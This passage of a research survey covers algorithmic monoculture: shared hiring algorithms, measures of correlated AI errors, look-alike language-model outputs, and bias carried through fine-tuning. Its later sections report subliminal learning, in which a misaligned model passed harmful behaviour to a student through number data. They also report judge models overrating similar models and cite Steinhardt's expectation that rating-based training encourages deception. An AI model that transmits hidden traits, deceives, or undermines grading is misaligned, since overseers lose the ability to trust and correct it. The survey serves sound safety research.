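| | Rival uses a person | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a person | 4.25 | 3.85 |
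| Firm uses the algorithm | 5.65 | 4.00 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and get 4.00 each. They would get 4.25 each if both kept their human evaluators. The combined value would be highest, at 9.5, if only one firm used the algorithm, but the other would then gain by switching to it. The loss comes from both firms using the algorithm, so a test of the algorithm alone would show only that it beats a human evaluator by 70% to 50%.

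Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm will produce this result if two conditions hold:

- **Preference for the first position.** When two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list is better on average than the second choice on the same list.
- **Preference for weaker competition.** The firm that hires second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

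The example meets both. The model also assumes that a candidate is worth the same to either firm and accepts any offer, that the firms know how accurate each method is, and that the human evaluators' errors are independent. The vendor gives both firms the same ranking, but two companies that adapt the same base model with their own data might get different rankings. The result would apply to them only to the extent that their errors still coincided.

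The theorem shows that sharing a better algorithm can be harmful, not that it usually is. In the example, harm occurs only if the algorithm spots Ana between about 68% and 75% of the time. Below that range, the firms will not both want the algorithm, and above it, the gain in accuracy outweighs the loss of a second opinion. The losses Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated were also modest. In one case with three candidates, the firms' combined result was about 4% worse, and in another with three firms, the value per firm was 0.551 instead of 0.552. Under Plackett–Luce, a standard model of ranking errors, sharing a ranking makes no difference.

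In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) studied a more general version with any number of firms and rankings. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.) They proved that the best possible total is at most twice the total firms reach when each pursues its own interest. The proof requires that no candidate have negative value and, roughly, that each ranking be more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. If there is no limit on how far rankings can violate the second condition, there is no limit on the loss.

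Hedden and Raghavan have since argued in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that critics overstate the case against shared algorithms. They doubt that separate evaluators make independent errors, since people share prejudices and algorithms often learn from overlapping data, and they point out that a shared algorithm can combine many separate assessments. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms hired best when they all used the average of their separate estimates, almost as well when each used its own estimate, and worst when they all used a single estimate. But someone still has to produce the separate assessments, and Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether combining them is practical. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that total welfare can improve greatly if firms consider their rivals' likely choices instead of simply following the shared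 algorithm's ranking.

Hedden and Raghavan also question whether a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work. If three candidates compete for two jobs, one will be left without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking, though sharing one may change who that is. With random rankings, each candidate's chance of being left out is one in three either way. This reply assumes a fixed number of places. Lenders that approve everyone above a certain score have no such limit, so if they all use the same score instead of separate ones, more applicants may be refused by every lender.

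## Measuring whether AI systems fail and answer alike

If every lender's software wrongly refuses the same applicant, the lenders may have bought similar software, or the applicant's file may be one that almost any software would misjudge. The applicant is equally badly off in both cases, but only the first would show that shared models make outcomes more alike. Researchers cannot tell from the refusals alone which explanation is correct.

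### A ratio for shared failures

*Picking on the Same Person*, which introduced a measure of outcome homogenization in 2022, compares how often all the systems fail the same person with how often this would happen by chance. For k systems, the measure is

H = P(all k systems fail the same person) / (f₁ × f₂ × ... × fₖ)

where f₁ is the share of people whom the first system fails, f₂ the share whom the second fails, and so on. The denominator is the rate of joint failure to expect if the systems fail people independently. H is 1 if joint failures occur at that rate, and above 1 if they are more common.

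In an example from the paper, two systems judge the same four people, and each misjudges two of them. If their errors were independent, the expected share of people misjudged by both would be a quarter. If both misjudge Alice and Bob, the observed share is a half, so H is 2. If one misjudges Alice and Bob while the other misjudges Angelique and Bernardo, no one is misjudged by both, so H is 0. Each system has the same error rate in both cases, so testing each one alone would not reveal the difference.

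The division keeps inaccurate systems from scoring high merely because they make many errors, but accuracy still limits how high H can go. Three systems that make identical errors have an H of 4 if each fails half the people, and 10,000 if each fails 1%. Comparing H between accurate and inaccurate systems is therefore risky.

### Tests of shared data and shared base models

The paper's tests of shared data used records such as 1,000 German credit contracts and US census answers from 3.6 million people. For each person in the census data, one classifier predicted whether they had a job, another whether they had health insurance, and a third their income relative to the poverty line. A joint failure meant all three were wrong about the same person. In one condition, all three learned from the same sample of people, while in the other, each learned from its own sample of the same size from the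 same source. The researchers ran 25 trials at each sample size and tried four types of classifier.

Error rates were almost the same in both conditions, but H was generally higher when the classifiers shared a sample. The gap narrowed as the samples grew, since classifiers learn nearly the same thing from two large random samples of one source. In some comparisons the gap vanished or reversed. Because both conditions used one source, the experiment shows an effect of sharing particular records but not how far H would fall if the data came from different sources.

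H was also higher for individuals than for racial groups, where it stayed near 1. An audit that compares only groups could therefore miss people whom every system fails.

The tests of shared base models fit the prediction less well. In one test, one classifier had to recognise whether a celebrity in a photograph was wearing earrings, and another whether they were wearing a necklace. To build these classifiers, the researchers either trained networks from random starting parameters, fine-tuned CLIP (an image model that OpenAI had trained on pictures and their captions), or kept CLIP frozen and trained a small component on its output. They expected H to be highest with frozen CLIP, where the classifiers share the most, and lowest with the networks trained from scratch. Instead, the networks trained from scratch had the highest H, followed by frozen CLIP and then fine-tuned CLIP.

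The researchers suggest that CLIP's much broader training kept the classifiers from picking up quirks of the celebrity photographs. The networks trained from scratch also had a shared source, because they had learned everything from those photographs. The result therefore suggests that a narrow shared dataset can align errors more than a shared base model does, but it does not show that sharing a base model is harmless.

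The language tests all started from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and included no models trained without a base model. Keeping RoBERTa frozen gave the highest H, as the researchers expected. But fine-tuning every parameter gave about the same H as BitFit, a method that leaves 99.92% of them unchanged, so the number of shared parameters is evidently a poor guide to how alike the failures will be. These results are also coarser than the image results because no person appeared in all four text datasets, and the researchers could only compare texts by whether they used male or female words.

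### Why unrelated systems can fail together

Consider three unrelated models that each err on 10% of cases. Independence predicts that all three will fail on 0.1% of cases. But cases differ in difficulty. If a tenth of them are so hard that each model gets them wrong 90% of the time, each must err on only 1.1% of the rest to keep its overall error rate at 10%. Even if the models err independently within each group, the rate of joint failure is

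0.1 × 0.9³ + 0.9 × 0.011³ ≈ 0.073

or 7.3%. H is then 73, although the models share nothing. A smaller difference in difficulty is enough to raise H well above 1:

| Error rate on the hard tenth | Error rate on the rest | All three fail | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 30% | 7.8% | 0.3% | 3 |
| 50% | 5.6% | 1.3% | 13 |
| 70% | 3.3% | 3.4% | 34 |
| 90% | 1.1% | 7.3% | 73 |

For two equally accurate models there is a simple formula. Let d be the chance that either model fails a given case. If nothing but difficulty connects their errors, then

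H = 1 + (variance of d) / (mean of d)²

H therefore exceeds 1 whenever some cases are harder than others, which is true of nearly any real dataset. A high H alone is not evidence of shared components or shared data.

The experiment with census records largely avoids this problem because it compares two values of H for the same people and tasks. Difficulty raises both values, so the gap between them is better evidence of sharing than either value alone.

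Using independence as the baseline overstates the effect of sharing, but adjusting for difficulty may understate it, because what is hard for one kind of system may be easy for another. If every speech recogniser struggles with an accent because they all learned from the same recordings, an analyst who excludes those cases as "hard" will remove the effect being measured.

### Joint failures of commercial systems

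For this reason, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) chose independence as their main baseline in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*. They studied three commercial systems for each of three tasks: recognising emotions in faces, recognising spoken commands, and classifying texts as favourable or unfavourable. The suppliers included Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM.

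On all 11 datasets, the three systems failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The table shows H for four of the datasets, calculated from the published error rates. The last column is the rate of joint failure divided by the error rate of the best system.

| Dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three fail | H | Share of the best system's errors that all three make |
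|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMNIST (speech) | 1.5%, 1.5%, 4.3% | 0.2% | about 200 | 13% |
| FLUENT (speech) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 1.0% | about 260 | 53% |
| WAIMAI (text) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 6.5% | 22 | 59% |
| EXPW (faces) | 27.2%, 34.8%, 37.8% | 18.1% | 5 | 67% |

H and the last column rank AMNIST and EXPW in opposite order. On AMNIST, H is about 200, yet a user whom the best system fails can usually find another that works. On EXPW, H is only 5, but switching fails two-thirds of the time. *Picking on the Same Person* proposes a measure like the last column for cases in which people can choose between systems, such as voice assistants.

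Toups and colleagues also examined whether joint failures were linked to difficulty. Ten people had labelled each face in one dataset, and joint failures were more common on faces where they disagreed. But joint failures exceeded the independence baseline even where the labellers all agreed. The researchers then fitted a model with hard and easy cases, like the one above. The best fits typically had 20% to 30% hard cases, with error rates on those cases two to five times the overall rate. The researchers call these values "quite extreme". If a quarter of cases have 3.5 times the average error rate, that quarter contains 88% of the errors, which seems plausible for a dataset that mixes clear and ambiguous photographs.

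A smaller study compared how well two AI models and two dermatologists judged whether skin lesions in 656 photographs were malignant, using biopsies to determine the correct answers. Both pairs failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and the dermatologists' results were even more alike than the models'. The models' joint failures closely matched the rate expected under independence on the 356 images that both dermatologists got right, but exceeded it on the 155 that both dermatologists got wrong. This is good evidence that the difficulty of the images explains much of the overlap in failures, though the study included only two dermatologists.

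Difficulty for human experts does not fully explain why the models fail together. Their rate of joint failure was 8.2 percentage points above the independence baseline on the darkest skin and 1.5 points below it on the lightest. The dermatologists showed no significant difference of this kind. A shortage of images of dark skin in the models' training data could produce such a pattern, but the study did not test this.

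The commercial systems' joint failures also persisted as the systems improved. When one system improved from one year to the next, on average only 10% of the improvement came on cases that both rivals had failed, although these made up 27% of the cases it could have improved on. Amazon's system for judging texts corrected 78 such failures on WAIMAI in a year and introduced 78 new ones. Toups and colleagues could not test whether the systems shared components or data, because the companies disclosed too little.

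### The same wrong answer

Two models that fail the same question may still give different answers, so matching wrong answers are more specific evidence of similarity than shared failure. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models agree when both are wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models and four options per question, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

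Looking only at questions that both models missed removes some of the effect of difficulty, but one wrong option can be much more tempting than the others. If the three wrong options attract 75%, 15% and 10% of wrong answers, two unrelated models will agree with probability

0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.595

which is almost exactly the average on the first leaderboard. The thermodynamics question that Wu and Lo studied has an option of this kind.

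A mistake in the answer key would have a similar effect, because two models that both gave the right answer would be marked as making the same error. As models improve, such questions would make up a growing share of their recorded errors, so agreement on errors would rise with accuracy even if the models agreed only on correct answers.

Agreement rose with accuracy. On the first leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 percentage points more often than two models of average accuracy. Sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. On the second leaderboard, sharing a developer added 6.6 points and sharing an architecture added 7.6, while the same difference in accuracy added 5.0. These associations suggest that shared origins matter, but models from one developer usually share data and training methods as well as components, so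 the regression can't show which of these is responsible.

Individual pairs can reveal more than averages. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. The figure was 97% for two Llama models, one of which Meta had built from a model related to the other. The Google and Writer models seem likely to have a common origin, because tempting wrong options can't plausibly explain almost complete agreement.

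Kim and colleagues also used 20 language models to rank 60 real résumés for a range of jobs. If 20 firms each ranked applicants for the same kind of job at random and interviewed the top quarter, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a different language model, about 20% got none. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because any sensible firm would reject résumés that are a poor fit for the job. A better comparison is with firms that all use the same model. They would interview the same quarter of applicants, so 75% would get no interview. The models' rankings had much in common, but many more applicants still got an interview when firms used different models.

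The effect on hiring was more mixed once each firm could hire only one person and each applicant could take only one job. Among the markets that used language models, firms did worst at hiring the strongest applicants when they all used the same model. They did best when each used a recent model from a different company, even though those models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model, because the few applicants it favoured had more offers to choose from.

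### Correcting agreement for accuracy

Accurate models agree often simply because they are often right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure that they call CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from the probabilities it gives the options. If the models give the right option average probabilities of a₁ and a₂, and each question has n options, then

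expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (n − 1)

The first term covers agreement on the right answer, and the second covers chance agreement on a wrong one. κ is 0 if two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and it cannot exceed 1.

If we treat each answer as certain, two independent models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree on 81.3% of them. If two models with that accuracy agree on 90%, κ is 0.46. Independent models that are right only half the time would agree on 33% of questions, so a pair with that accuracy would reach the same κ by agreeing on 64%. Raw agreement would make the more accurate pair look much more alike, even though κ is the same for both.

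The correction does not remove the effect of difficulty. Two unrelated models that each fail 90% of the hard tenth of questions and 1.1% of the rest would have a κ of about 0.51, even if they picked among the wrong options at random.

Goel and colleagues calculated κ for 130 language models on two collections of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. κ was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the researchers concluded that difficulty was not an important cause of the trend. This makes the trend more credible, but doesn't show how much difficulty contributes to the overall level of similarity.

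Comparing only models from different developers also makes it less likely that one model was derived directly from the other, but developers may still use much of the same training text. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, and Mamba, an alternative to the Transformer, seemed to show it too. These preliminary results suggest that training explains the trend more than architecture does, though the study could not separate the effect of shared data from other causes.

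Even the estimate of a question's difficulty depends on which models researchers use to make it, as Jo, Garg and Raghavan found with OpenAI's models. If every model in the sample misses a question, the question may be hard, or the models may share a gap in their knowledge.

Whatever its cause, similarity creates a problem when one language model grades another, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will accept the mistake as correct. Goel and colleagues asked models to grade answers without an answer key. A large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model to be right 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice version of the test, however, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%. Across nine judges, models that were more similar to a judge got higher marks from it, even after the researchers controlled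 for accuracy.

### Similarity in open-ended answers

A request for a poem or a slogan has no right answer, so accuracy cannot explain why models respond alike. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each. They measured similarity with an embedding model, which turns texts with similar content into similar lists of numbers. The similarity score is close to 1 for near-identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

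The researchers report detailed results for 25 models. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models once produced the same motto word for word, which their shared developer could explain. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, used several of the same phrases to advertise phone cases.

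As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues reported that answers to different requests had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that this baseline is far too easy to exceed, because two people who answer the same question will use many of the same words, whatever they think. They therefore looked for pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. Half of these pairs scored above about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8.

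By comparison, 61% of Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8, even under a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so a real effect remains. However, the 61% measures similarity among repeated answers from a single model, not agreement between models. Average similarity between models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and the low end is about what Schaeffer and colleagues found for different ideas. Any group of writers who sometimes had the same idea would also score above a baseline of only different ideas.

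The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* concerns metaphors about time. The version that Schaeffer and colleagues criticise says the answers form two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. Another version calls them two regions of a two-dimensional plot and says that the comparison with different requests is not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 of the original answers by what they compared time to. Rivers appeared in 90% of them and weaving in 3%, so the answers were extremely concentrated on one idea, with no second large cluster. Time was also an unusually favourable example for showing that models answer alike, because it was among the least diverse of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried with newer models.

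People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, so the models may only be reproducing a human habit. Neither study compares the models with people who answered the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett that included people. On its creative tasks, language models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did. This is better evidence that models are unusually similar than a high score alone, but it doesn't identify the cause.

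Jiang and colleagues do not settle the cause, but they mention overlapping training data, similar methods of adjusting models to human preferences, and training on text that other models produced. The wording of requests also has an effect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried asking models to avoid clichés or to choose something other models would not. The most effective rewordings reduced the share of answers with the most common idea from 48% to about 35%, excluding answers with no clear single idea, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. Some of the uniformity therefore reflects models' default behavior rather than a limit on what they can do.

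### Similar representations inside models

Models might also grow alike because they are learning about the same world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Its evidence concerns representations, the lists of numbers that a network produces internally for each input. Researchers can compare a vision model with a language model by giving one photographs and the other their captions, then checking whether the same items are close together in both models' representations. Huh and colleagues found that the distances between items become more similar across the two kinds of model as the models get larger.

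A vision model and a language model need not share any components, so this evidence suggests a common subject more strongly than a match between two chatbots would. But the two models may still share data in a broader sense, because people choose what to photograph and what to mention in a caption, and both kinds of model may learn those choices.

Later work questions how general the convergence is. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models appears only with a measure based on nearest neighbours. This measure counts how many of an item's nearest neighbours in one model are also among its nearest neighbours in the other. With 1,000 items and ten neighbours each, unrelated models would share about 1% of neighbours by chance. A high overlap would show that two models place the same items near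 each other, but the distances between groups of items could still differ.

Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, challenge the evidence. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), they argue that some of the apparent alignment may come from chance correlations, because the number of possible correlations keeps expanding. This resembles the baseline problem with joint failures. If the similarity expected between unrelated models rises with their size, measured similarity can rise without the models converging.

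Another objection accepts the alignment and rejects the explanation. Huh and colleagues describe the world as a set of events with certain probabilities. In their account, a good model's representations encode how much more often two events occur together than chance would predict:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

This is pointwise mutual information. If a and b are the failures of two systems, the ratio inside the brackets is H. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that a probability distribution over events is not itself a representation, so representations cannot converge on it. The objection counts against the Platonic language more than against the practical claim that different models learn similar statistics. But models learn those statistics from records of the world, and if the records share a bias, the models can converge on that bias too.

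Convergence on reality would explain why accurate models agree when they are right, but it does not so easily explain why their mistakes are also more alike, as Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found. Misleading questions and faulty answer keys could account for some of this similarity, while overlapping training text could produce agreement on both right and wrong answers. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train equally accurate models on different data and compare their mistakes on the same questions.

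## Whether flaws in a base model pass to the systems built on it

Even separately built models often make the same mistakes, but the 2021 Stanford report was more concerned with systems that share a base model. Bommasani and colleagues argued that emergence and homogenization are more dangerous together than apart. Their argument has three premises:

1. Much of what a foundation model does arose in training without anyone designing it, so nobody knows all of its flaws.
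2. Systems adapted from a base model inherit its flaws.
3. Many systems share the same few base models.

A flaw that nobody knows about could therefore appear in many systems at once, which is why "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" calls aggressive homogenization "risky business". The argument depends only on emergence being unplanned, not on abilities appearing suddenly or only in large models.

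Sharing a base model does not by itself make flawed systems more common. Suppose that 1,000 applications inherit every flaw of their base models, and that any base model has a 10% chance of a serious unnoticed flaw. If each application has its own base, about 100 of them will usually be flawed. If they all share one, there is a 90% chance that none is flawed and a 10% chance that all are. The average is 100 either way, but a flaw in the shared base leaves users with no sound alternative. If only a fifth of the applications inherit any given flaw, the worst case falls from 1,000 to about 200. The risk therefore depends heavily on how many applications inherit a flaw, and Bommasani and colleagues make the very strong claim that all adapted models inherit flaws "blindly".

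### Steinhardt's reply

Steinhardt, in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, a 2021 commentary on the report by Bommasani and colleagues, agreed that emergence and homogenization were the right themes but thought they had not fully worked out the implications. Steinhardt took emergence to mean a qualitative change caused by a quantitative one, as when rising temperature melts ice. Larger models might therefore develop dangerous abilities, such as hacking, before anyone was ready for them. Steinhardt also expected training on human ratings to encourage deception, and better planning to make it more feasible.

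In this account, homogenization matters because it slows the response to problems. Developers cannot easily change the enormous collections of text and images used to train their models, and society may depend on those models by the time a problem becomes apparent. Steinhardt estimated that a new ability takes six months to five years to become ubiquitous, while institutions often take years or decades to respond to a new technology.

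This version of the argument requires only that people be slow to replace or regulate the models, not that flaws survive adaptation. *Demand for LLMs* found that developers switch models quickly, but a new model trained on much the same text may have much the same problems. GPT-3's arithmetic, one of Steinhardt's examples of rapid change, is weaker evidence than it seemed in 2021 because the scoring rule accounts for some of the jump. Still, a legislature can easily be too slow to respond to an ability that develops gradually over a year.

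### Biases that survive fine-tuning in vision models

Fine-tuning changes a model only in response to the examples it contains. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, use a simple linear classifier to explain why this lets old biases survive. For an example with features x and correct label y, which is 0 or 1, one training step changes the classifier's weights by

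−η (p − y) x

where p is the predicted probability of label 1 and η sets the size of the step. If a feature is zero in every example, its weight never changes. A classifier that has learned to treat a yellow square as a sign of a dog will go on doing so, however long it trains on photographs without yellow squares.

In a deep network, each parameter affects the response to many features, so fine-tuning might accidentally weaken an association the base model has learned. To test this, Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, trained a network on the altered collection and adapted it to other image tasks. They then measured how often adding a yellow square to a correctly classified image made the adapted network misclassify it.

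| Data for the new task | Only the last layer retrained | All layers retrained |
|---|---|---|
| No yellow squares | Bias survives | Bias survives, but is weaker |
| Yellow squares spread evenly over all classes | Some bias survives | Bias disappears |

The bias survived even when only a small fraction of the original photographs had squares, and its strength after adaptation did not depend on how large that fraction was.

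Biases that nobody planted can also survive fine-tuning. Networks trained on ImageNet associate round yellow shapes with tennis balls. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned such a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with no tennis-ball class, and found that pasting a yellow circle onto a picture still skewed the network's predictions. The circle did not have this effect on a network trained only on CIFAR-10.

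Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They trained one network to tell men from women in photographs of celebrities, and others to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned every layer of these networks to recognise 11 other attributes, using 1,024 photographs for each. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in how often a network wrongly detected an attribute. The network that had learned gender was no more biased than the others on seven attributes, but it was more biased on four, including earrings and bags under the eyes.

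More data reduced the inherited bias. With about 512 photographs for earrings and 4,096 for bags under the eyes, the choice of starting network no longer mattered. Inheritance was also more likely when gender was a useful clue to the attribute, and when the attribute was harder to see than gender.

Rebalancing the fine-tuning photographs also helped. In one test, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes in the fine-tuning data, and MoCo, a widely used pre-trained network, ended up with a gap of 46 percentage points between the sexes. Raising women's share to 30% cut the gap to 27 points with no loss of accuracy. At 40% the gap was 5 points, though accuracy fell slightly.

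Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues found more persistent bias because they froze layers. Freezing explains only part of the difference, since the bias towards yellow circles persisted even when every layer could change. The content of the data also matters, because CIFAR-10 contained nothing that would make the network unlearn its response to yellow circles, whereas the celebrity photographs included men and women both with and without each attribute.

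This links the first two premises of the Stanford argument. Developers can deliberately collect examples that contradict a bias only if they have noticed it. Unknown flaws are therefore more likely than known ones to survive adaptation, unless the new data happens to correct them.

How a base model was trained may also affect whether it passes on its flaws. In *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning*, Ranjit, Ray and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on labelled collections such as ImageNet-21k were more likely than self-supervised models to keep their biases after finetuning. Since most foundation models are self-supervised, experiments with supervised ImageNet networks may overstate how much bias foundation models pass on.

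### Weaker inheritance in language models

*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest evidence that a base model's flaws do not automatically pass to the systems built on it. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on two tasks, inferring people's occupations from online biographies and recognising toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. The fine-tuned models had familiar biases. They recognised surgeons more reliably from biographies with "he" than from those with "she", and they wrongly flagged harmless comments that mentioned certain groups, such as gay people.

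To test whether these biases came from RoBERTa, Steed and colleagues tried adding random noise to its word representations, removing gender associations from them, and replacing the whole model with an untrained network of the same design. On the biographies, the biases after fine-tuning stayed roughly the same each time. The untrained network got 80.4% of occupations right, compared with 86.3% for RoBERTa, but it had similar gaps between "he" and "she", which cannot have come from pre-training because the network had none. On the toxic comments, starting from the untrained network or adding noise modestly reduced the typical bias, but not the largest biases.

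The fine-tuning data explained much more of the gender gap in correct answers than RoBERTa's own bias did. A 10% rise in the share of an occupation's biographies that used "she" was associated with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of correct answers for "she" to correct answers for "he". A drop in RoBERTa's own bias as large as the one the researchers' correction produced for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that ratio.

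This contradicts the vision results less than it seems to. Steed and colleagues had more than 400,000 biographies and almost 130,000 comments, far more than the few thousand photographs that were enough to erase inherited bias in Wang and Russakovsky's experiments. Both datasets also bear directly on the biases Steed and colleagues measured. A company that fine-tunes a model on a few hundred examples should expect it to inherit more of the base model's bias.

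Even so, good data did not fully solve the problem. When Steed and colleagues balanced the number of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation, RoBERTa's biases after fine-tuning hardly changed. Such changes sometimes helped, but only in models without pre-training. The researchers point out that balancing the numbers did not change the biographies' wording, so a model can still learn that people describe male and female surgeons differently.

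Systems that rely on prompting are less protected from the base model's biases, because no fine-tuning data overwrites them. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt Adapted Language Models* contrasts its results with those of the fine-tuning studies and reports that biases in base models such as Mistral carry over when developers adapt the models with prompts.

### Traits that spread through unrelated data

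A shared base model can also help a trait spread from one adapted system to another, even if the base never had the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues, who first reported this in 2025, call it subliminal learning (*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, 2026).

In their main experiment, they told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, then had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% afterwards. Students trained on numbers from a model with no such instruction did not change in this way.

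A harmful trait also passed from one model to another. A GPT-4.1 model that was broadly misaligned, meaning it gave harmful or malicious answers to ordinary questions, generated numbers to train a student, another copy of GPT-4.1. Cloud and colleagues removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the control students.

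The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student were different models. The exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which passed preferences to each other. An OpenAI developer has said that these two have the same starting parameters, while GPT-4.1 mini and nano do not.

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps to explain this. Suppose a teacher and a student start with the same parameters, and the teacher's parameters then change by a small amount d. On any set of inputs, this changes the teacher's outputs by about Jd, where J is a table of how strongly each parameter affects each output. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its parameters change by

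s = η JᵀJd

where η is again the size of the step. The two changes then satisfy

d · s = η |Jd|² ≥ 0

so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. It moves towards the teacher unless d has no effect at all on those outputs. The calculation needs a common starting point, because otherwise J would be different for the two models. But it covers only one small step, so it doesn't show how strong a trait will become in practice.

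### What carries the trait, and how far it spreads

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced subliminal learning to a single direction in the model's activations. Instructing a teacher model to love cats shifts its activations by roughly the same vector on every input, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. A student model trained on those numbers can imitate them by learning a similar vector, which also makes it favour cats. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it generated the numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student. Different models represent "cat" differently, so a vector that explains one model's numbers is of little use to another.

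Researchers disagreed for much of 2026 about whether the effect depends on LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that freezes the base model and learns a small correction to its weights. The correction's rank is the number of independent directions it can use. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest at middling ranks and vanished when they fine-tuned every parameter. Transfer was also sensitive to the system prompt. At one rank, a Qwen student named the wolf 50.4% of the time when tested with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% with an empty one.

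In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) argue that the peak at middling ranks came from poorly chosen learning rates. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank and fell steadily as rank increased. With about 25,800 sequences from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with a rank-1 correction named the cat 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. Penalizing large weight changes and adding more distinct examples also strengthened transfer, so LoRA is not the only cause. But Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that produced the strongest preference in each case, so their figures show how large the effect can be rather than its usual size.

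A shared base is not strictly necessary either. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of small students on number sequences and compared them with control students. The table shows how many students had a stronger preference than every control, and those students' typical gain.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain, in percentage points |
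|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Traits passed between unrelated models too often for chance to explain, but the effect was usually very weak. When the student learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of sampled text, pairs with the same base model did not consistently show stronger transfer than other pairs. Companies often train small models on the probabilities of larger ones, so using different base models would not reliably stop traits from spreading this way.

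Most of these experiments concern harmless preferences, but *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a skill can spread too. One copy of a Qwen model was trained to count letters and then wrote answers to ordinary instructions. A second copy trained on those answers got better at counting letters, while a control student stayed at the base model's accuracy of 26.6%.

### Emergent misalignment

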